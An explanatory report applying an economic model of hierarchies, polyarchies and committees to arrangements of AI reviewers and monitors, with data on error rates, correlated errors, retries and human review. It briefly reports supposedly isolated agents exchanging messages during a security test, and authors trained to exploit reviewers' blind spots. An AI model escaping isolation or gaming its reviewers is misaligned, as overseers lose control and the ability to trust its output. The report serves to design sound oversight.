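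In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 888 model-written proofs that mathematicians had already marked as valid or invalid. The table shows selected results from both studies. HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs are sets of programming tasks.

| Reviewer | Work | Good accepted (p1) | Bad accepted (p2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | HumanEval | 73.8% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o, explanation and correction | HumanEval | 26.8% | 0% |
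| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict only | HumanEval | 73.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict only | MBPP | 41.5% | 6.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1, verdict only | QuixBugs | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | Proofs | 78.9% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Proofs | 78.1% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proofs | 96.4% | 62.1% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's acceptance rates are almost identical to those of the reviewer in the running example (80% for good projects and 30% for bad ones). The basic condition that p1 is larger than p2 nearly always holds. In one exception, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 9 of 40 correct QuixBugs programs and 12 of 40 buggy ones when it also had to explain and correct them, though a difference that small could be chance.

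At β = 1, the fixed-error model would favour a polyarchy for most of the code reviewers, because they were strict (p1 + p2 below 1), and a hierarchy for all the proof reviewers, because they were lenient.

The prompt works somewhat like a reservation level. When GPT-4o also had to explain and correct, it rejected 77 more correct HumanEval programs but only four more buggy ones. That trade is worthwhile only if β is above about 19. But a prompt's effect is hard to predict. Asking Mistral Small for an explanation made it more lenient on the same tasks, raising p1 from 64% to 69% and p2 from 7% to 15%.

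The choice of AI model matters at least as much, as the last three rows of the table show. More computation may not help, since GPT-5.5 had nearly the same error rates at its two highest effort settings. Harder problems affected the models differently. Among 91 proofs of doctoral-level problems, GPT-5.5 accepted only 53% of the valid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 still accepted 96%.

None of these rates necessarily applies to other work. The buggy programs in HumanEval contain planted faults, and Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs that a model had judged inconsistently across repeated checks. Agents also do longer and messier work than writing a single function or proof.

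Some studies check only what the reviewer accepted, so they don't count false rejections. In *LemmaBench* (2026), human experts agreed with 67% to 83% of a model judge's acceptances. That percentage depends on how many of the proofs were good, so it gives neither p1 nor p2.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) covers both errors, using an agent that checks each step of a proof. The agent caught all 10 invalid proofs in the test and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. That is encouraging, but a reviewer that misses a quarter of invalid proofs would still catch all 10 about 6% of the time. Comparing such papers also requires checking their labels, because this one uses "false negative" for accepting an invalid proof, while Jin and Chen use it for rejecting correct code.

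### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In another dataset of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, by about two percentage points in the first dataset and seven in the second. More accurate models also made the same mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies.

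In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in 130 models. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and adjusted for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

A reviewer that can only accept or reject has just one way to be wrong about a project, so the overlap in reviewers' errors depends only on whether they err on the same projects. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8%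 for the best single model.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], nine such judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise this above 2.6.

Newer and better models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On a second dataset, about safety, the three models were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. This is the case from the jury theorem in which voting lowers accuracy because most voters get the hard questions wrong.

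If two reviewers' errors in the running example had a correlation of 0.56, requiring a second approval would reduce false acceptances from 30% to 21%, rather than to the 9% expected if their errors were independent.

The figure of 0.56 may be too high, however. If the answer key is wrong, every judge that gets the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Suppose that two judges err independently on 5% of items and 3% of the key is wrong. Their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.33, even though their real errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed their estimate for ten smaller models, but those models were right only 63% of the time. Wrong labels make up a much larger share of the apparent errors of a judge that is right 92% of the time.

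Using models from different developers helps in some studies but not in others. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judges to check labels for online shopping.

| Task | Correlation within a model or family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Rough estimates, small models | 0.91 (same model) | 0.59 |
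| Shopping labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Choosing the better response, frontier models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The last row comes from Hossain and colleagues, who compared three Gemini models with one another and with models from other companies. They found much less overlap (0.07) between frontier models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small judges to six frontier judges raised the panel's equivalent number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% without the small judges, which suggests that greater independence doesn't make up for lower accuracy, at least when every vote counts equally.

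Correlations can be even higher in other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Yet *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on a different measure, though several other models were almost interchangeable. Knowing how independent a particular pair of reviewers is on a given task therefore requires measuring it.

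Reviews are least independent when they come from asking the same model several times. In the study of rough estimates, one model's repeated answers to a question varied randomly around its average answer, so repetition would remove only the random part of the error.

Kong and colleagues' own proof checker is a hierarchy whose reviews are not independent. It reviews each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight reviews do. A single review accepted 81% of valid proofs and 23% of invalid ones. Eight independent reviews with those rates would together accept 19% of valid proofs and almost no invalid ones, but the checker's eight reviews together accepted 79% and 15%. This was still an improvement over a single review, because acceptance fell by eight percentage points for invalid proofs and only two for valid ones, but the test used only 94 proofs.

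The reason models share mistakes is less clear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a specialized decision model, a different kind of judge, was wrong in the same places as language models. It lists training data, a tendency to read instructions literally and unwritten conventions among the possible causes, but its data can't show which of them are responsible.

### Reviewers that resemble the author

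In the basic model, a reviewer's chance of accepting a bad project doesn't depend on who produced it. But an AI model that reviews another model's work may have learned the same misconceptions. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong.

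Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judges marked free-text answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

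Suppose the reviewer in the running example shares the misconceptions behind 40% of an author's bad projects, and always accepts those projects. It then accepts 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58% of the author's bad projects, instead of 30%. A second reviewer with the same misconceptions would also accept every project in that 40%.

Evidence that models prefer their own outputs regardless of quality is more mixed. A model may rate its own answers highly because they are good, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the model's ratings with trusted judgments of the same answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) also controlled for quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while two weaker Claude models hardly did and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers lower. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges favoured their own family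 by about 3 to 4 percentage points and a third disfavoured its own by about 3. *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong pattern among frontier judges, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) detected no family preference. Shared mistakes therefore seem a more dependable reason to avoid similar reviewers than self-preference.

AI reviewers may, by contrast, underrate work by people. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), all the judge models underestimated the correctness of human-written code by a large margin.

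### Reviewers that see an earlier verdict

In a cascade, following earlier verdicts is rational, but language models can also follow verdicts that deserve no weight. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes how an earlier score may reach a later judge by accident, for example as a tag on a revised draft or a label from a previous stage. According to *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), Kapetanovic and colleagues showed that a prior score for the same item pulls a judge's score towards it.

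In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four models answer questions, then showed them made-up answers attributed to other models and let them answer again. Agreement among the other models was much more effective at getting a model to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. Labels that gave the other models authority made a model more likely to follow their answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

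Telling a model to resist doesn't solve this. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found that such instructions make a model reject correct advice along with the incorrect. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found something similar in judges that were given an incomplete record along with the texts to be checked. The judges relied on the record and missed errors. In a test on only 24 pairs of texts, a warning that the record was incomplete made three of the four judges check the texts again. Those three again caught most or all of the errors, but they also raised more false alarms. In both studies, the instruction changed what the model trusted overall but didn't help it tell good advice from bad.

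Withholding earlier verdicts avoids the difficulty if the reviewers really are separate. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a security test.

### When every reviewer checks against the same wrong instruction

Sah and Stiglitz assume that all reviewers agree on what makes a project good, and that the organization shares their standard. AI reviewers usually check work against a written instruction. If the instruction is wrong, they can agree perfectly and still approve the wrong thing.

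Suppose a company instructs an agent to remove duplicate customers from a database by deleting records that share an email address. The agent follows the instruction and deletes the records of married couples who share an address. Each reviewer correctly judges that the result matches the instruction and accepts it.

Reviewers accept such work as often as they accept good work, since by the wording it is good. Let s be the share of bad projects that satisfy the wording, and h(p) the probability that a structure accepts a project when each reviewer accepts it with probability p. The structure then accepts bad projects with probability

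s·h(p1) + (1 − s)·h(p2).

The table uses the running example with s = 20% and reviewers who otherwise err independently.

| Structure | Good accepted | Bad accepted, correct instruction | Bad accepted, wrong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Two in series | 64% | 9% | 20% |
| Three in series | 51% | 3% | 12% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 22% | 35% |
| 57 of 101 | 100% | 0% | 20% |

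The term s·h(p1) means that no structure, however large, can accept good projects more than 1/s times as often as bad ones, which here is five times. If only 10% of projects are good, a project has at most a 36% chance of being good, even if a thousand reviewers unanimously accept it. If the gain from a good project equals the loss from a bad one, the company should then reject everything.

A reviewer who knows what the company originally wanted can stop more bad projects without rejecting more good ones. Suppose one of the two reviewers in series has this information and accepts work that merely satisfies the wording 30% of the time, the same rate as for other bad projects. The pair then accepts 12% of bad projects instead of 20%. Adding a third ordinary reviewer instead would achieve about the same reduction, but it would also cut the share of good projects accepted from 64% to 51%. The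 informed reviewer must be able to stop a project alone, however. In a majority vote of three, the other two would often outvote it, and 74% of the work that merely satisfies the wording would pass.

A reviewer needs evidence to know the intent, such as the original request or the chance to ask. Reviewers that guess at unstated wishes cause false rejections. In Jin and Chen's study, 14% of the explanations for rejecting correct code cited a requirement that nobody had stated, and another 12% relied on a misreading of the stated one. The step-by-step proof checker did not accept three valid proofs because they depended on unstated conventions in their fields.

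Making an instruction more formal does not prevent errors if a model writes it. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), models turned descriptions of programs into post-conditions, which state precisely what a program's output must satisfy. Some post-conditions were too strong and rejected correct outputs, while others accepted wrong ones. Every automatic check based on a faulty post-condition would repeat its error.

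### Work that changes to pass review

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a bad project has a fixed chance of passing. An agent, however, can revise its work after each rejection and submit it again.

Suppose the proposer may submit up to five versions of a project, and reviewers judge each version independently. A bad project that stays bad then gets past a single reviewer with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%, the same as in a polyarchy of five. It gets past two reviewers in series with probability 1 − 0.91⁵ = 38%, compared with 9% for a single submission. If revisions are unlimited, a hierarchy will eventually accept almost any project.

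Revision is meant to turn bad work into good work, but whether it does depends partly on the reviewer's reasons, which the basic model ignores. When Kong and colleagues counted a rejection only if the AI model also gave sound reasons for it, the average share of invalid proofs correctly rejected fell by 12 percentage points. An author who follows unsound advice may change a correct step and leave the real error in place, so the next version gets a new verdict without being any better.

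Training can have the same effect on a larger scale. If developers reward an AI author for work that a reviewer accepts, they also reward the mistakes that the reviewer overlooks. Gaps in the reasoning and incomplete arguments accounted for nearly 90% of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted. As the author makes more of these mistakes, the reviewer's p2 rises even though the reviewer hasn't changed.

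Requiring several judges to agree before work enters the training data doesn't remove the mistakes they share. Hossain and colleagues trained small models on data containing mislabeled examples that had passed such a vote. When these examples made up at least 20% of the data, the models separated good responses from bad ones less clearly, though any change in how often they preferred the right response was too small to measure.

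One precaution is to keep the reviewer that guides the work separate from those that decide whether to accept it. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, lets the author model revise its proof in response to one reviewer's comments. Three separate runs of GPT-5.5 then see only the problem and the final proof, and two must accept it. A human checked ten accepted proofs that GPT-5.5 had written with the help of such comments, and all ten were correct. But GPT-5.5 was both author and judge here, so the judges' mistakes are unlikely to be independent of the author's. Ten proofs are also too few to rule out a substantial error rate.

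## How should AI agents that review delegated work be arranged?

A system can review an AI agent's work by requiring it to pass several checks, letting any one of several reviewers release it, or putting it to a vote. Sah and Stiglitz call these designs hierarchies, polyarchies and committees. Their formulas can be used to work out which design suits a given portfolio, but an agent can easily resubmit rejected work, and that can change which design is best.

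### Common designs in the model's terms

| Agent design | Work goes ahead if | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Successive approval gates | every gate accepts it | Hierarchy |
| Several monitors that can each block it | no monitor objects | Hierarchy |
| Alternative reviewers who can each release it | any one accepts it | Polyarchy |
| Panel of judges | at least k accept it | Committee |
| Two judges, and a third if they disagree | two accept it | Majority of three, working in turn |

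Any veto rule creates a hierarchy, so monitors that can each block the work form one even if they run at the same time. AI researchers use different names for some of these release rules. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes "pessimistic" voting, in which any rejection is final, and "optimistic" voting, in which only a unanimous rejection counts.

*HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for faulty citations, shows how much the rule for combining checks matters. It combined the same three database lookups in three ways.

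| A citation passes if | Genuine citations accepted | Faulty citations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| all three databases confirm it | 27.1% | 16.5% |
| most of them confirm it | 79.9% | 58.3% |
| at least one confirms it | 95.1% | 74.9% |

The order of these results is more informative than the percentages, because the lookups only approximate what an AI checker does. In the same test, AI checkers with access to several databases tended to flag a citation as soon as any one database had no match. They wrongly flagged 43% to 48% of genuine citations, compared with about 5% for a cautious rule-based checker. So a single agent with several tools can behave like a hierarchy even if nobody designed it as one.

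Published advice on AI agents mostly favours hierarchies. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) recommends review at successive stages when an error in one component can affect another or when the output will reach users. Sah and Stiglitz's model supports this insofar as such errors cause large losses. The opposite advice, to let any one reviewer release work when mistakes cause small losses and most work is good, is an inference from the economics.

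### A design with three reviewers

Suppose three AI reviewers from the running example judge an agent's work, and 90% of its submissions are good. Each reviewer accepts 80% of good submissions and 30% of bad ones. If the gain from releasing a good submission is 1, β is one ninth of the loss from releasing a bad one. The table shows the profit per submission before review costs.

| Loss from a bad release | β | No review | One of three must accept | Two of three | All three |
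|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.800 | 0.827 | 0.785 | 0.458 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.400 | 0.564 | 0.698 | 0.447 |
| 20 | 2.2 | −1.100 | −0.421 | 0.374 | 0.407 |

Under the condition for the best k, one approval is enough if the loss from a bad release is at most about twice the gain from a good one. A majority is best if the loss is about 2 to 18 times the gain, and unanimity is best above that. A rough draft that somebody will edit anyway might need only one approval, while a change to a live payment system might need unanimity.

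When the stakes are equal, review adds little value. Using three reviewers in parallel gains only 0.027 more per submission than releasing everything unread, and it takes an average of 1.3 reviews per submission. It is therefore worthwhile only if a review costs less than about 2% of the gain from a good submission.

When a bad release loses 20 times as much as a good one gains, requiring all three reviewers to approve lets through only 0.3 bad submissions in every 100, but it also rejects 44 of the 90 good ones. Using two reviewers who must both approve would give an average payoff of 0.396 per submission, nearly as much as using three.

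*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) applies Sah and Stiglitz's model directly to AI reviewers. Li and Hai had 28 language models approve or reject items in four tasks, such as checking programs and checking claims against evidence. They used half of the items to estimate error rates and correlations, then chose voting thresholds for values of β from 0.25 to 4 and tested them on the other half.

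Choosing the threshold according to β, as if the models erred independently, reduced the loss from errors by about 13% compared with majority voting. Accounting for correlations between their errors raised the reduction to 16%. A developer who knows the reviewers' error rates and the stakes can therefore get most of the benefit without measuring correlations, at least on tasks like these. Taking a majority of three answers from the same model hardly helped. The tasks were short questions with known answers, so longer agent work could give different results.

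The same arithmetic can guide the choice between two reviewers. *AgentProofBench* (2026) compared ways of checking what web agents had done. Programs that a model wrote to check the outcomes accepted 77.8% of valid outcomes and 3.5% of failed ones. A model that judged the outcomes directly accepted 98.6% of valid outcomes and 31.7% of failed ones. Direct judging has the higher expected payoff when β is below 0.74. If 90% of the work is good, β is below 0.74 when a bad release loses less than about 6.6 times what a good one gains. The test had only 36 valid outcomes, so the break-even point is approximate.

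### What retries do

The calculations above allow one submission per task, but resubmission gives bad work more chances to pass. If an agent that can't do a certain task may make ten fresh attempts, and the reviewers judge each one independently, the probability that one gets past two gates rises from 9% to

1 − (1 − 0.09)¹⁰ ≈ 61%.

This is also the acceptance probability of ten parallel chains with two reviewers each. Retries turn a hierarchy into a polyarchy of hierarchies.

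They also give wrongly rejected work another chance, which makes strict review less wasteful. For the last two columns of the table, suppose the agent's work is always good on 90% of tasks and always bad on the rest, and that a bad release causes a loss of 20.

| Gates | Bad work passes: one attempt / ten | Good work passes: one attempt / ten | Best limit on attempts | Profit per task at that limit |
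|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% / 97% | 80% / 100% | 1 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 9% / 61% | 64% / 100% | 2 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 2.7% / 24% | 51% / 99.9% | 4 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.8% / 8% | 41% / 99.5% | 7 | 0.77 |

With three gates, allowing up to four attempts raises profit from 0.41 to 0.64 but doubles reviews per task from 2.3 to 4.6. Too many attempts can be worse than none. With two gates, for example, a limit of ten loses 0.32 per task.

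The limit matters because good work leaves the queue faster than bad work. Two gates reviewing 100 tasks release most of the good ones in the first few rounds. After four rounds, about 1.5 good tasks and 6.9 bad ones remain, so a submission that arrives for the fifth time is bad 82% of the time.

The case for combining more gates with a limit on retries is an inference from the model, and it depends on reviewers judging each attempt independently. If they always gave the same verdict on work with the same flaw, retries would not improve the chances of acceptance for either good or bad work.

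Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested the effect of retries in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models of the time, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, write many programs for each task in the HumanEval benchmark. The first program to pass the benchmark's ordinary tests counted as the model's answer, and the researchers then used a larger set of hidden tests to check whether it was correct. When the penalty for a faulty program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared.

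Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B show why. The model wrote a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The ordinary tests passed every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. On a hard task, each attempt therefore had about a 22% chance of producing a faulty program that passed and a 13% chance of producing a correct one. By their formulas, this model should stop after two attempts if a faulty program does as much harm as a correct one does good, and after one if it does twice as much harm.

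More attempts also can't make up for a poor checker. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) writes the probability of success on a task as the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, multiplied by the chance that an accepted answer is right. More attempts raise only the first chance. As Stroebl and colleagues point out, a weak model can therefore never match a strong one whose first answer is right more often than the weak model's accepted answers.

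Retries are safer when attempts fail independently of one another. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the error rate and cost of systems that retry until an attempt passes. If every new attempt in the running example has a 90% chance of being good, regardless of earlier failures, the share of bad work among releases stays the same however many attempts the system allows. That share is 4.0% with one gate, 1.5% with two and 0.6% with three, and a release takes an average of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2 attempts, respectively. Developers can test whether failures are independent by checking whether work accepted on later attempts is worse than work accepted on the first.

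*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that repeating a check on the same piece of work and taking the majority verdict improves reliability if the checks are independent. It notes that the proof doesn't cover generating new answers. The proof also doesn't cover repeating a check until it passes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a system that reruns an unreliable test until it passes will accept work that passed by fluke. It recommends recording every run of a check, along with the version of the work, to show how many tries each acceptance took.

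### Experiments with whole agent systems

Most experiments on groups of agents compare ways of dividing the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All the systems had the same tools and similar computing budgets. In "centralized" teams, one agent assigned tasks to others and checked the results. In "independent" teams, the agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers without comparing them.

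The results depended mostly on the task. Teams scored 57% to 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question at once. They scored 2% to 15% lower on software engineering and 39% to 70% lower on a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. Teams tended not to help when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

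The experiment can't show whether a hierarchy or a polyarchy is better in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, because changing the team changed who did the work as well as who reviewed it. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and only 4.4 in centralized ones, which seems to favour central review. But these factors come from an analysis of the agents' logs and measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. Teams failed tasks 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The models date from 2025, and the software results are based on 20 tasks per configuration.

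*The More the Better?* (2026) addresses the question more directly, because its agents review financial memos for defects. It compares one agent that reviews the whole memo with several agents that divide the review. The only additional defects a divided review can catch are those the single agent misses, but there is no similar limit on the false alarms it can add. If three specialists each independently and wrongly flagged 10% of sound memos, and any flag was enough to reject a memo, they would reject about 27% of sound memos. The paper recommends comparing a divided review with the single agent run three times, since both use the same number of calls.

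Unlike the reviewers in Sah and Stiglitz's model, agents that review work can often rewrite it too, so they can spoil good work. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026), a Mistral model often replaced proposals that were already correct, while a Qwen model with almost the same options usually kept the original, even when it could have been improved. Requiring a reviewer to present evidence before overruling the author reduces both the corrections it can make and the damage it can do. How much power to give a reviewer is therefore a separate question from how accurate it is.

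In long jobs, developers also have to decide how often to place a gate. Frequent checks cost more, but rare ones waste more work when something has gone wrong. Suppose each step costs 1 and succeeds 98% of the time, and a perfect check costs v. If a failed check sends the agent back to the previous one, the average cost per completed step with a check every k steps is

(k + v) / (k × 0.98ᵏ).

The best interval between checks is seven steps if a check takes as many resources as one step, and 13 if it takes five times as many. Zhao and colleagues derive a formula of this type, which correctly predicted the best interval for every resource requirement they tried in tests with GPT-6 Astra. They used an automatic check, so the best interval might be different for a fallible AI reviewer.

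### Human review as a limited resource

Human reviewers can catch errors that AI reviewers share, but they have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) up to April 2026.

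| Measure | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that about 2.4 times as many pull requests received a human review as before, but the total number of pull requests grew faster. Humans approved about half of all pull requests without any comment, both before and after the change. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it wouldn't reveal faults that nobody had noticed yet.

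If some silent approvals go to code that nobody read, human review is much weaker than it looks. Suppose a careful reviewer accepts 95% of good submissions and 5% of bad ones. If the same reviewer approves half of all submissions unread, the false acceptance rate rises from 5% to 52.5%. He et al. couldn't tell how carefully reviewers had read the code. They recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review and deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review.

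The model can help with that decision. Suppose two AI reviewers from the running example judge each submission first, 90% of submissions are good, and a bad release causes a loss of 20. Without a person, the system releases only what both reviewers accept. The table shows what a careful human review would add if the person's errors are independent of the AI reviewers'.

| AI verdicts | Good / bad per 100 submissions | Gain per human review |
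|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 57.6 / 0.9 | 0.24 |
| They disagree | 28.8 / 4.2 | 0.70 |
| Both reject | 3.6 / 4.9 | −0.17 |

A company with time to read a third of the submissions should therefore read those on which the AI reviewers disagree. That would raise profit per submission from 0.396 to 0.628. In the last row, human review loses money because even a careful person would release a few bad submissions, each costing 20.

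This ranking also depends on how independent the AI reviewers are. If their verdicts on bad work had a correlation of 0.5, both would accept more of the same bad submissions, and the gain from reading work that both accept would rise from 0.24 to 0.57. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a model of organizations that combine people and agents, includes a design for this problem in which a person decides every case on which the agents disagree and a random quarter of those on which they agree.

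### What to measure before choosing a structure

The formulas require the share of good submissions, the loss from each kind of error and each reviewer's two error rates. A single accuracy score can't replace the two error rates. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) found that reviewers with similar overall scores could make different kinds of mistake. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.4 in one reviewing system prevented about 27 false acceptances per test run but added 238 false rejections. In another system, the same replacement prevented 78 false acceptances and added 44 false rejections. Developers should therefore measure both rates again whenever they change the underlying model.

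Developers also need to know how often reviewers make the same mistake. A working hierarchy doesn't reveal this, because it stops at the first rejection and the next reviewer never judges the work. Developers can instead give every reviewer the same sample of work of known quality, without showing them one another's verdicts, and then count the errors each possible rule would have made on that sample. For retries, the sample should include several attempts at the same task.

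Known samples may differ from the work that arrives later, so a company should also audit a random sample of real decisions. The auditor should know what the company originally wanted and should not see the earlier verdicts. Let A be the share of submissions that the system accepts, a the share of accepted work that the audit finds good, and b the share of rejected work that it finds good. The system then accepts good work at the rate

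A·a / [A·a + (1 − A)·b].

Replacing a and b with 1 − a and 1 − b gives the rate for bad work. Calculating either rate requires b, and measuring b requires auditing rejected work.

Such audits can change the assessment of a reviewer. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), an automatic checker rejected 83 of 137 failed retail tasks and 16 of 92 successful ones, so 84% of its rejections were right. But only 40% of the tasks were successful. If the checker had the same error rates on a portfolio where 90% of the work was good, 72% of its rejections would be wrong. An audit of 100 rejections would be enough to reveal this.

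Rare false acceptances take more auditing to find. In the design with three gates and one attempt per task, about 0.6% of released work is bad, so auditors who checked 100 releases would find no bad work more than half the time. They would need to check about 500 releases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that is bad.

An audit of rejected work should cover many tasks. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checking programs that models had written for particular tasks and found that 88% to 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every submission for their task. When every submission for a task is rejected, the task may be too hard for the agent, but reviewing a few of the submissions can show whether the program is wrongly rejecting work.
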